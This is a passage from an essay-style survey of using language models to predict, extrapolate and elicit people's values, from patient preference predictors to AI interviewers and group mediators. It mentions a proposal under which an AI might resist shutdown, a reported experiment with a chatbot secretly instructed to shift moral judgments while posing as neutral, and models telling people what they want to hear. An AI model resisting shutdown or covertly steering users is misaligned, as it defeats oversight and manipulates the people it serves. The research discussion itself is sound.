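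The choice of data raises further problems. People use social media to present a flattering version of themselves, though Earp and colleagues point out that they may do the same in traditional advance directives, for example by exaggerating how much they value family or religion. Private messages may reveal things people never wanted their families to read, so the proposal is to seek consent in advance where possible and let people exclude material. Running the model on a local computer would also avoid sending private data elsewhere.

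Relatives may not want a prediction to determine a patient's care. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported tools that predict patients' preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five based decisions on the patient's best interests and saw no use for a prediction. Some surrogates also feared that hospitals would use the tools to deny expensive care.

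One suggestion for avoiding several of these problems is to have the model draft an advance directive while the person can still read, correct and approve it. The prediction would then be a starting point for the person's own thinking.

### Copying someone's mistakes

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would decide in the present situation and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. Surrogates and predictors are usually tested on a narrower question, which is whether their predictions match what someone says about an imaginary case, often after little thought.

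A model that predicts a person's present answers more accurately would also reproduce their errors more accurately. Suppose a man says he would never want a ventilator because he believes that nobody who goes on one ever comes off it. A model that predicted his present answers perfectly would predict this refusal. But his answer, like Fred's request for box A, rests on a false belief, and he might accept at once if a doctor explained that he would probably need the ventilator for only three days. A moral judgment could similarly rest on prejudice, or on an argument that the person would reject after an hour's discussion.

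Current models also fail to reproduce some of people's mistakes. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, digital twins tended to answer factual questions correctly where the real people did not. A simulation of the man might therefore accept the ventilator because the model's training text contained accurate information about ventilators. Nobody could tell from the answer alone whether this had happened or the model had correctly predicted what he would decide once he knew the facts.

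## Can a model answer as a more reflective version of someone?

A language model can play someone's reflective self, the person as they would be after learning more, thinking longer or becoming more like the person they want to be. A one-sentence prompt is enough to get a fluent answer, but it is much harder to find out whether the person would ever reach the same answer. Political scientists faced this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to estimate how voters would choose if they knew more about politics.

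### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political surveys often include a short quiz, with questions such as which party controls the House of Representatives. Researchers can use the scores to compare people from similar backgrounds who know different amounts. If well-informed renters support a policy more often than other renters, perhaps the others would support it too if they knew more.

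To turn this idea into an estimate, researchers fit a formula to the survey answers:

P(support) = F(a + bx + ck + dxk).

Here x describes a person's background, for example 1 for a homeowner and 0 for a renter, and k is their knowledge, from 0 to 1. F is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers choose the a, b, c and d that best fit the answers. The last term, dxk, is an interaction, which lets knowledge affect homeowners and renters differently. The researchers then set k to 1 for everyone, leave each person's background as it was, and calculate the new level of support. Real studies use many background variables, such as age, income and religion.

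Suppose the policy would allow more blocks of flats, and everyone currently has a knowledge score of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out F and let a = 0.4, b = 0.1, c = 0.3 and d = −0.4.

| | Share of the population | Support now | Estimated support if fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Homeowners | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 55% |

Knowledge raises support among renters by 15 points and lowers it among homeowners by five, so the total rises by only five.

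Larry Bartels applied this method to the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He explains in *How smart is the American voter?* that people's actual choices fell about halfway between their estimated informed choices and the results of a coin flip. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, took the same approach to opinions about policy. The book connects the method to a theory on which people's interests are the preferences they would have with perfect information. It quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who included in that information what people would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice", which quizzes about politics don't measure.

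The main weakness of the method is that informed people may differ from others in ways the survey did not record. Well-informed renters might care more about housing, trust the government more or hold different values, and any of these could explain their support for the flats. Teaching the other renters the same facts might then not change their views. Adding background variables helps only with differences the survey measured.

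A general quiz may also measure the wrong knowledge. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) used randomised experiments to test the effect of specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. These facts changed people's political judgments in ways that measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture. Survey estimates can therefore overstate the influence of knowledge, because of unrecorded differences between people, or understate it, because the quiz omitted the facts that mattered.

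*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the statistical method with deliberative polling on the same respondents and found broadly similar results. Under both methods, knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions, but most of these effects cancelled out across the population. Substantial shifts remained on a significant minority of issues. The agreement is good evidence for the statistical method, because participants in a deliberative poll learn about the issues and then answer again themselves. But two methods will easily agree on issues where both find little change. Similar totals also don't show that the statistical method correctly predicted which individuals would change their answers, since it predicts the same shift for every renter with the same quiz score.

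### Asking for what someone would have wanted

With a language model, a developer can describe the reflection in words instead of looking for people who have already done it. In *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Trott (2024) proposes giving a very capable model the single goal of doing what some person X, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted" it to do. The AI's builders would choose X.

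The tense of the instruction makes it refer to X as they were before any superintelligent AI existed. X's later wishes would not count, so an AI that followed the instruction would gain nothing by manipulating X. Trott also expects a more capable model to understand the instruction better. The proposal does not guarantee that people could switch the AI off, and Trott accepts that the AI might resist if it concluded that X would have wanted it to.

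Commenters objected that a language model without further training continues a text the way such texts usually continue, rather than obeying instructions. If the prompt is the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a good model should write fiction, because no such factory exists and a web page with that title would almost certainly be a story. Developers now train chatbots to follow instructions, which answers part of this objection. One commenter made a related point that still applies, contrasting proofs that there are infinitely many primes, which appear on the web in many correct versions, with blueprints for a working fusion power plant, which nobody knew how to draw.

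Nobody has written down the conclusions a particular person would reach after long reflection. Current models can find correct answers that weren't already written down, most clearly in mathematics, but there a computer can check the proof. A model asked for a wiser version of someone may instead draw on the many novels and memoirs in which characters grow wiser, and add the patience, regret and moderate opinions that authors usually give them. Readers might find the result convincing because it follows a familiar pattern.

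Another commenter pointed out that Trott had reinvented CEV for a single person, without the coherence condition. Once the goal is written down, someone still has to make a machine that pursues it faithfully and is good at working out what X would have wanted.

Several objections in the discussion concern path dependence, a broader form of Railton's worry about the order in which someone's beliefs change. Someone's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they trust it, and therefore which arguments they accept later. The phrase "for a while" is also vague, since it could mean an afternoon with a newspaper or ten years in a monastery. Some commenters replied that an AI could still do very well by aiming for any of the many outcomes that people would love. One also guessed that moderate improvements, such as doubling someone's intelligence and letting them think ten times as long,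 might lead in a fairly consistent direction even if unlimited reflection would not.

### The artificial moral adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose a more limited role for software. Their adviser would take moral principles from its user, collect the relevant facts and report which option fits those principles best. Someone who cares about animals might ask for a restaurant that serves meat only from non-intensive farms. Many people could not state their principles that precisely, so the adviser would ask what they consider right in various situations and work out rules from their answers.

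This adviser is modelled on the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth used to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It is impartial, unemotional and consistent, and otherwise like a normal human being. But Firth's observer has one verdict for everybody, while the artificial adviser tells each user what they ought to do given their own principles. If one of those principles is mistaken, good information will only help the user act on it more effectively.

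Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to revise their principles when they dislike the advice. For example, the adviser might tell a utilitarian to give most of their income to charity. The user could then accept that large donations are a duty, settle for giving a third, or abandon utilitarianism. This is reflective equilibrium with outside help, in which the adviser works out an unwelcome consequence of the person's principles and the person decides what to change. In Trott's proposal, the machine would also have to predict that decision.

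The design favors some moral views over others. Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to install "moral filters", for example to stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. They also hope the adviser could suggest alternative values and perhaps persuade people to adopt them. They consider moral relativism indefensible and describe an adviser that starts from the user's own ethics as a practical first step away from relativism.

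### Facts, reasoning and character

Answering "on reflection" can mean answering with more facts, with more reasoning, or with a different character. Suppose Maya buys cheap chicken, knows little about farming, and strongly objects to cruelty to dogs. She also wishes she cared less about convenience. A researcher could ask a model to predict how each kind of improvement would affect her views on eating chicken.

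| Operation | Instruction to the model | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts | Answer as Maya would after learning how farms raise these chickens | Tell Maya the facts and ask her again |
| Supplying reasoning | Answer as Maya would after comparing her views on chickens and dogs | Give Maya the arguments and time to think, then ask her again |
| Changing the character | Answer as Maya would if convenience did not sway her | Wait until Maya has changed, which may take years or never happen |

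Supplying facts seems like the simplest operation, and Fred needed only facts to choose the right box. A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, describes how an AI could do this. The AI would build a model of the person's decisions that separates their values from their beliefs, replace the false beliefs with true ones, and run the decision again.

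A researcher has no such control with a prompt. The simulated Maya may already show knowledge of farming that the real Maya lacks, just as digital twins answered factual questions better than the people they represented. Her "before" answer would then be wrong, and the new facts would seem to make too little difference. A short quiz on farming would reveal this problem. A researcher would find it harder to notice if a page of facts about suffering chickens also led the model to portray her as more compassionate.

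Supplying reasoning raises a different difficulty. A capable model may detect that Maya's views on chickens and dogs conflict, but she could resolve the conflict by no longer eating chicken, deciding that her concern for dogs is sentimental, or finding a difference between the animals that justifies treating them differently. Predicting her choice requires knowing which of her convictions she holds most firmly, and a model does not gain that information by being better at philosophy than she is.

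Someone has to choose how the character changes. Maya has said that she wants to care less about convenience, so the last instruction in the table follows her own ideal. A request for "a wiser Maya" leaves wisdom undefined, so the model's moral defaults have more influence over the answer. That request also combines all three operations, so if the answer changes, nobody can tell whether facts, arguments or a new character changed it. Researchers could find out by testing each operation separately. They would also need to test them together, because facts about chickens might affect only a version of Maya who already cared less about convenience.

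### Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

The studies of interviews and digital twins had models predict only people's present answers. To test a reflective self directly, researchers could have a model predict what each person will conclude after a particular course of learning and thinking, then have the people complete that course. The test would need a control group and a baseline that predicts no change.

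*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) studied a much simpler change of mind. It reused an experiment in which people rated their agreement with statements about immigration or about oil and fuel on a scale from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could then change their own rating. The researchers gave 12 openly available models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants and had each model simulate every participant going through the same steps. With three rounds per participant, this gave 1,023 cases for each model.

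Proma and colleagues measured social influence by correlating the change in a participant's rating with the gap between their first rating and the other people's average. The correlation was about 0.32 for real people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The exception was a small model, Qwen3 4B, whose correlation was close to zero. The models changed their ratings more overall than real people did, and a simulated person's change was only weakly related to the corresponding real person's.

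The design may exaggerate the difference. The prompt told each model to write a short rationale "explaining your update", which suggests that the rating should change. The measure of influence also uses the first rating in both quantities it compares, so regression to the mean can look like social influence. If a first rating is high by chance, it will tend to be above other people's ratings, and the second will tend to be lower, even if seeing those ratings has no effect on the model. Real people's answers vary by chance too, but the researchers had adjusted the models' settings to make their replies more varied. Asking for a second rating without showing the other opinions would have measured the regression to the mean.

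Proma and colleagues also found signs that some models drew on knowledge the participants may have lacked. Models that reason at length before answering gave an average first rating of 1.45, compared with about 2.25 for people. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and the researchers suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the false ones.

These results concern only beliefs about facts, and the models simulated people from short descriptions. A stronger model given a two-hour interview with each person might be less easily influenced. Even so, the results show an error to look for when a model simulates someone's more reflective self. If the model changes its answers too readily, a researcher who shows it a moral argument will wrongly conclude that the argument would persuade people who would actually keep their opinion after reading it.

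### Can one adviser understand every possible life?

Even an accurate simulation would face objections that David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised in the 1990s against Railton's fully informed adviser. Both argued that nobody could be fully informed in the way the theory requires. As Shemmer (2011) summarises the argument in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, the adviser must know what each possible life would be like for the person living it in order to judge which would be best. But seeing an event from one point of view can make it impossible to see it from a conflicting one, and the adviser would have to see it from all of them at once.

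In a 1995 review of Rosati's article, the philosopher Kurt Norlin explains why choosing between lives differs from comparing ice creams. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change someone's tastes, so they can try peach next and compare the two. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser that could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and therefore no basis for preferring either.

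Sobel considered an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next and recovers all the memories at the end. As crazy88 explains in a post, remembering a life after many others may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. Sobel also worried that a person's idealised selves at 30 and at 60 may give conflicting advice, because the person's views change over time. His other worry was that an adviser used to a near-perfect existence might think the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might misjudge a life with a serious brain injury by comparing it with the life before.

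One reply is that these arguments defeat only the demand for complete information. Norlin observes that Rosati might accept an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing. Sobel did not reject idealisation altogether either. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) answers the philosopher David Enoch, who had asked why anyone should correct desires if desires themselves make things good. Enoch noted that people charge a watch's battery because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating it. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a careful tester would have the person clear their palate between flavours and would vary the order,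 without assuming that any flavour was the right answer.

Another reply, specific to CEV, is that an AI could use an extrapolation as fallible evidence of what someone values, whereas Railton's theory defines a person's good and so has to work in every case. The LessWrong post proposes a parliament, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of a person who started from different ages and developed in different ways, and these versions would vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life or lose any memories, and voting provides a way to settle conflicts between a person's younger and older selves.

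The post acknowledges that the parliament still has problems. No member could compare their own life with all the others, so each might value parts of it too much or too little. If most of the possible lives drove the person insane, choosing members at random would produce what the post calls "a vote by the mad". Detailed simulations might themselves deserve moral consideration. The proposal also doesn't resolve the worry that idealised selves would look down on ordinary lives.

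A researcher can easily build a crude version of this parliament by having a language model answer as Maya the farmer, Maya the nurse and Maya the grandmother in separate conversations. None of these versions will remember the others, so amnesia is unnecessary. But the method does not resolve Sobel's objection that some lives can be judged only from experience, because the model writes about farming from other people's descriptions, and nobody has described what farming would be like for Maya. The members may also be less independent than they seem, because one model writes all their answers.

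### Is the reflective self still the same person?

Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about. Suppose a person hurts friends by freely pointing out the friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand the harm, but if the person has little empathy, they may not care what the empathetic adviser wants for them. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of them would want it. Shemmer quotes Rosati's suggestion that such a person could object that the adviser is "not really her".

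Rosati was not sure how far this objection went. According to Shemmer, she allowed that the adviser's view can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person want a better-informed perspective. This helps with Maya, who wants to care less about convenience and so might accept advice from a version of herself who cares less about it, but it would not help someone who had never wished to be more empathetic. Rosati also warned that a process that changes so much of a person might add morally repugnant traits.

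Using a language model makes it harder to tell whether the more reflective version is still the same person. When someone changes through reflection, they can usually remember their earlier views and explain what changed their mind. A simulated reflective self has no such history with the person, because the model generates the change.

Shemmer adds that an adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for the less informed person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make a theory of well-being circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for the person, which is what the theory is meant to explain. He imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion, a choice that the available information permits but does not require. The convert may want the less informed person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for that person to do so. Shemmer therefore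 proposes that the adviser give only advice it could justify to the less informed person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust.

A language model can easily meet part of this condition, because it can state its reasons and answer questions about them. The person can then reject any reason that does not apply to them, even before anyone decides whether the advice should count. Running the model several times could also reveal choices like the religious conversion. If the reflective Maya converted in three runs out of ten after reading the same material, her reasons for converting were probably not decisive. Converting in all ten would not show that her reasons were decisive, since the model might simply favour that ending.

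## Can an AI interview reveal values without changing them?

A language model can also just ask questions and leave the reflecting to the person, which avoids the main doubt about a simulated reflective self. But the choice and wording of the questions can still influence the answers, and in a transcript, helping people discover their values may look much like supplying those values.

### Choosing the next question

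*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model questions someone until it can predict their decisions. Unlike the moral-graph interviewer, it doesn't have to identify the values behind those decisions. In the moral task, GPT-4 had five minutes to learn when, if ever, a participant thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

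GPT-4 chose each question by following a prompt rather than a formal method. The prompt included the conversation so far and an instruction to ask the question whose answer would reveal the most beyond what the participant had already said. The question had to be short, free of jargon and about something new. In one version, GPT-4 asked open questions, such as how extreme hunger affects the ethics of stealing bread. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, for example about someone who can afford the bread but finds the shop closed. In a third, it invented borderline cases, such as stealing from a large corporation to feed a family. One participant replied that this would probably be fine, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not.

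Participants then judged new cases that the researchers had written, and GPT-4 used each transcript to estimate how likely the person was to say yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability GPT-4 gave to the answer the person chose. An estimate of 0.8 for yes scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no. The researchers also calculated the score after each minute and measured the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the interviewer learns quickly.

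All three versions predicted participants' moral judgments better than GPT-4 did without any information about the participant. None did significantly better than a paragraph in which participants explained their own views, although only about 30 people tried each method. The interviews tended to take less mental effort than writing the paragraph.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's judgments. The share of interviewed people who said yes to each moral case was close to the share among people who had written a paragraph. With groups this small, a shift of ten percentage points on any one case could easily have gone unnoticed. Because nobody judged the cases before the interview, the comparison would also have missed opposite shifts in different people that cancelled out.

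### Turning a conversation into a reward model

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes an interviewer designed to prompt people to reconsider. Participants watched a simulated farmer gather apples on a small grid shared with three others, and taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a four-step conversation.

1. The system sorts recordings of the farmer into groups of similar behaviour and shows a typical one from each. The user judges whether it is respectful and explains why.
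2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others. A user who cares only whether the farmer stays in its own orchard might, for example, hear a suggestion about collecting rubbish.
3. Users who change their definition can go back over the examples. Seven of the 21 participants did so.
4. The system looks through new recordings and asks about the one it finds hardest to classify.

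For the last step, the model gives a probability p₁ that the user would call a recording respectful and p₀ that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|.

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so the system would ask about the first recording.

The finished reward model is the same language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It gives new behaviour a reward of 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀, and 0 otherwise. A developer could then use one person's reward model to train an agent, without averaging that person's views with anyone else's.

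A second study, with nine participants, applied the method to dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The system used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of a version that collected explanations without reflective dialogue, and with that of simple neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples per person.

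| Method | Respectful farmer | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farmer scores average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would get 50%. Pooling labels failed for the farmer because participants meant different things by respect. They used 12 features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. They agreed more about the car, where the simple networks beat the language model when given enough examples. The dialogue needed only four examples for the farmer and six for the car, so its main advantage is that it works with very little data.

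The gain from reflection is harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test cases only after the dialogue, and several told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. Only the reflective model had this dialogue as input. The reflective model's higher score could mean that it captured their original definition better, or that it helped change the definition and then predicted the new one. Labels from before the dialogue would have helped separate these explanations.

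Blair and colleagues regard such revisions as a benefit, because people in unfamiliar situations often construct preferences instead of recalling existing ones. Few people, for example, have a settled view of respectful apple-picking. But if the conversation constructs the preference, different but equally sensible suggestions might have led to another one.

### What a long interview can miss

A longer conversation does not necessarily reveal more about hard choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas that set one value or obligation against another.

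GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of participants' answers from the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about them. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time. Twenty-six people also answered four fixed follow-up questions. Predictions from the fixed questions were 39.4% accurate, compared with 40.2% for the tailored ones. Tailoring questions to each person, the central idea of the 2023 method, made no detectable difference to accuracy.

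A second model searched the transcripts for anything that could have prevented GPT-5's errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of cases it found no evidence that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews were still informative about personality, since the tailored follow-ups raised how often GPT-5 named someone's Myers-Briggs type within two guesses from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that people had described their general traits, which were relevant to many dilemmas but settled few of them.

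The bread interviews probably did better because the questions and the test covered the same narrow subject. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past choices that involved the same trade-off as the decision to be predicted. Their fixed questions already did this to some extent, for example by asking about a forced compromise, so useful questions may have to be very close to the decision. But the closer a question is to the decision, the more easily its wording can affect what the person decides.

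### Reflection before a group discussion

An AI interviewer can also prepare people to deliberate with one another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, to different ways of preparing for an online discussion. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police.

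Everyone first read a neutral briefing. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot, which asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. A second group wrote answers to similar questions alone, and a third watched an unrelated video. The researchers scored the discussions on a Discourse Quality Index, which gives higher scores when people give reasons, respect others and their arguments, and look for agreement.

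They report the differences as Cohen's d,

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in two conditions and s is their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within each condition. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that had reflected alone (d = 0.27). A d of 0.31 is fairly small. It means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group. In a random pairing of one group from each condition, the chatbot group would have the higher score about 59% of the time.

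The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the effect size compared with the video rose to d = 0.38. Groups without opposing views discussed the policy about equally well in every condition. Gemma 4 both interviewed participants and scored their messages, so it might have given higher scores to a style of argument it had encouraged. Its scores were consistent with those from a different model and with human checks of 108 messages.

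A better discussion does not prove that people's stated values are truer. Someone can politely give sophisticated reasons for an opinion they would abandon after learning one more fact, and someone with excellent judgment may explain their views badly. Changes in people's opinions are more relevant. Before the discussion, 30.1% of people who had used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end, the average total change was almost the same in all three conditions, at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and the direction of change did not differ either.

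Li, Qian and colleagues suggest that the chatbot sped up changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. This is encouraging evidence that the chatbot did not push people strongly in one direction. Reflecting alone left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did (d = 0.14), so it was not neutral either.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

An interviewer with an aim can behave in much the same way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

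For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Its prompt described it as a neutral coach and told it to introduce considerations through questions and comparisons. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

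| Conversation | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Towards a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

For the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, Teng and colleagues report effect sizes (d) of 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness immediately after the conversation. Two weeks later the values were 1.04 and 2.27, though the abstract gives the last figure as 2.07. The usual formula produces smaller values. For strictness, dividing the change by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings gives about 0.95 both times, which is still a large effect. The abstract says the effects grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones.

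The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and regression to the mean would move them the same way. To check for this, the researchers divided the control ratings into high and low groups. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute chats, so the immediate effect was probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell without any persuasion, so regression may account for some of the lasting shift towards leniency. Ratings of how much punishment the acts deserved changed much less consistently, so it is doubtful that the conversations altered people's values very deeply.

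It is unclear how much participants noticed the persuasive chatbot's influence. They rated it about as likeable and convincing as the control, and Teng and colleagues infer that they were unaware of its influence. But those ratings do not measure awareness, because a person can notice that a chatbot is influencing them and still enjoy the conversation.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

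Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found a temporary shift even when the chatbot was told not to take sides. They asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city. ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini served as a "thinking partner" that was not allowed to recommend a decision or argue for any value. A comparison group read a fixed list of considerations written by AI models.

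Immediately afterwards, people who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than people who had read instead (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the change came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power. All three companies' models moved people in the same direction. By the next dilemma, which participants answered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The chats took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra thinking may explain some of the effect.

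This matters for any system that records someone's values at the end of an interview, as moral-graph elicitation does, because the conversation may have affected those values most at that point. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the interview, using a separate method as well, and asking again later.

### Comparing models with deliberative polls

Influence can also improve a person's views, as when a model corrects a mistake about what a policy would do. *DeliberationBench*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, uses four deliberative polls to look for this kind of influence. In a new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from the polls, talked with one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of participants discussed the proposals with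 the model, and the rest discussed travel.

For each of 65 proposals, the researchers compared the average change after a conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction, both for political proposals (p = 0.02) and for proposals about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel conversations showed no such relationship, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the result.

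Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while talking to a model left it practically unchanged. One possible reason is that models tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but the experiment did not test this.

The match in average changes would be good evidence of informed opinion if the models supplied the same facts as the polls' briefing materials, but much weaker evidence if the models and the materials shared a bias. The researchers advise against training models to imitate the polls because a model could sometimes improve on them.

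The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. In the thinking-partner experiment, too, people's ratings of the AI did not predict how much their values shifted. So how much someone likes an interviewer is a poor guide to how much it has influenced them.

### Telling clarification from persuasion

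The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, show how hard it is to tell when an AI has distorted someone's values. Under these rules, a change of values is not distortion if the AI helped the person express what they already valued, corrected a factual mistake, or offered a perspective that the person thoughtfully adopted and felt was authentically theirs. These exceptions are sensible, but the last depends on a feeling that skilful persuasion can also produce.

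A direct test would randomly assign people to interviewers that lean in opposite directions. This would extend the reversed stories proposed for the moral graph to whole interviews. Suppose people like Maya rate how acceptable it is to buy cheap chicken, and the average is 6 out of 10. One interviewer then focuses on the birds' suffering, another on the family budget, and a third talks about travel. Afterwards, their groups average 4, 5 and 6, respectively. The one-point gap between the first two groups measures the effect of the interviewers' opposite leanings. Both groups also ended below the travel group, by 1.5 points on average, and this shared drop might be clarification.

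It might also be a bias that both interviewers share, since three companies' models moved people the same way in the thinking-partner experiment. Using human interviewers for some participants would help test this. The experiment with moral ratings could not make this comparison, because its chatbot never pushed a high rating higher or a low one lower. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype that stages a structured disagreement with the user and then summarises where the two sides agreed, differed and might still agree. An AI that always opposes the user's first opinion would create the same problem.

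If an interview clarifies people's values, they should also contradict themselves less often when they later see the same case or a slightly different version of it. They should give much the same answers when a second interviewer questions them a few weeks later. If the two interviewers lead the same person to firm but opposite answers, the consistency has come from the interviewers.

These comparisons need a neutral control, and the experiments used four different kinds.

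| Control | Experiment | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | Li, Qian and colleagues | Any reflection on the subject might have the same effect |
| Solitary writing | Li, Qian and colleagues | Any attentive conversation might have the same effect |
| Unrelated chat | Teng and colleagues; *DeliberationBench* | Any reflection on the subject might have the same effect |
| Fixed AI text | Rahman and colleagues | The conversation took more time and effort |

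A delayed retest is useful but ambiguous. The shift in value priorities faded by the next task, while the moral ratings stayed changed for two weeks, but only the chatbot that changed the moral ratings was trying to persuade. A lasting change can be successful manipulation, and a fading one may mean only that people forgot the arguments, as may have happened after America in One Room. Researchers could test for forgetting by reminding half the participants of the reasons they gave at the time. If those participants return to the view they held then, forgetting probably explains much of the fading. The reminder may also bring back some of the AI's influence, because Rahman and colleagues found that people's written advice reused words and ideas from their conversations with the AI.

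Finally, researchers can tell people what the interviewer was doing and ask whether they still endorse the result. *AI and My Values* (2026) offers a useful format for this. Participants rated how much AI answers sounded like them, without knowing that some came from a persona with the opposite values. They then learned which answers were which and discussed their ratings. After a moral interview, researchers could similarly show people the interviewer's instructions, along with answers from people whose interviewer had the opposite instructions.

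Endorsement after the disclosure would still be imperfect evidence. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence on their attitudes. The disclosure would be more informative if two groups had interviewers with opposing instructions. If the groups' answers move closer together once people know the instructions, the disclosure has probably undone some of the steering. If the gap stays as wide, people may sincerely endorse answers that still depend on which interviewer they had.

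## Do machine-drafted group statements express considered agreement?

A mediator model is a language model that drafts statements meant to win a group's agreement. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation. In experiments, groups usually endorsed its statements, and their members' views on the underlying questions moved somewhat closer together. But people can accept the same wording and still disagree about what to do, and there are signs in the experiments that this often happened.

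### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes a procedure for groups of about five people that takes about 15 minutes per question.

1. Participants have five minutes to write a private opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
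2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
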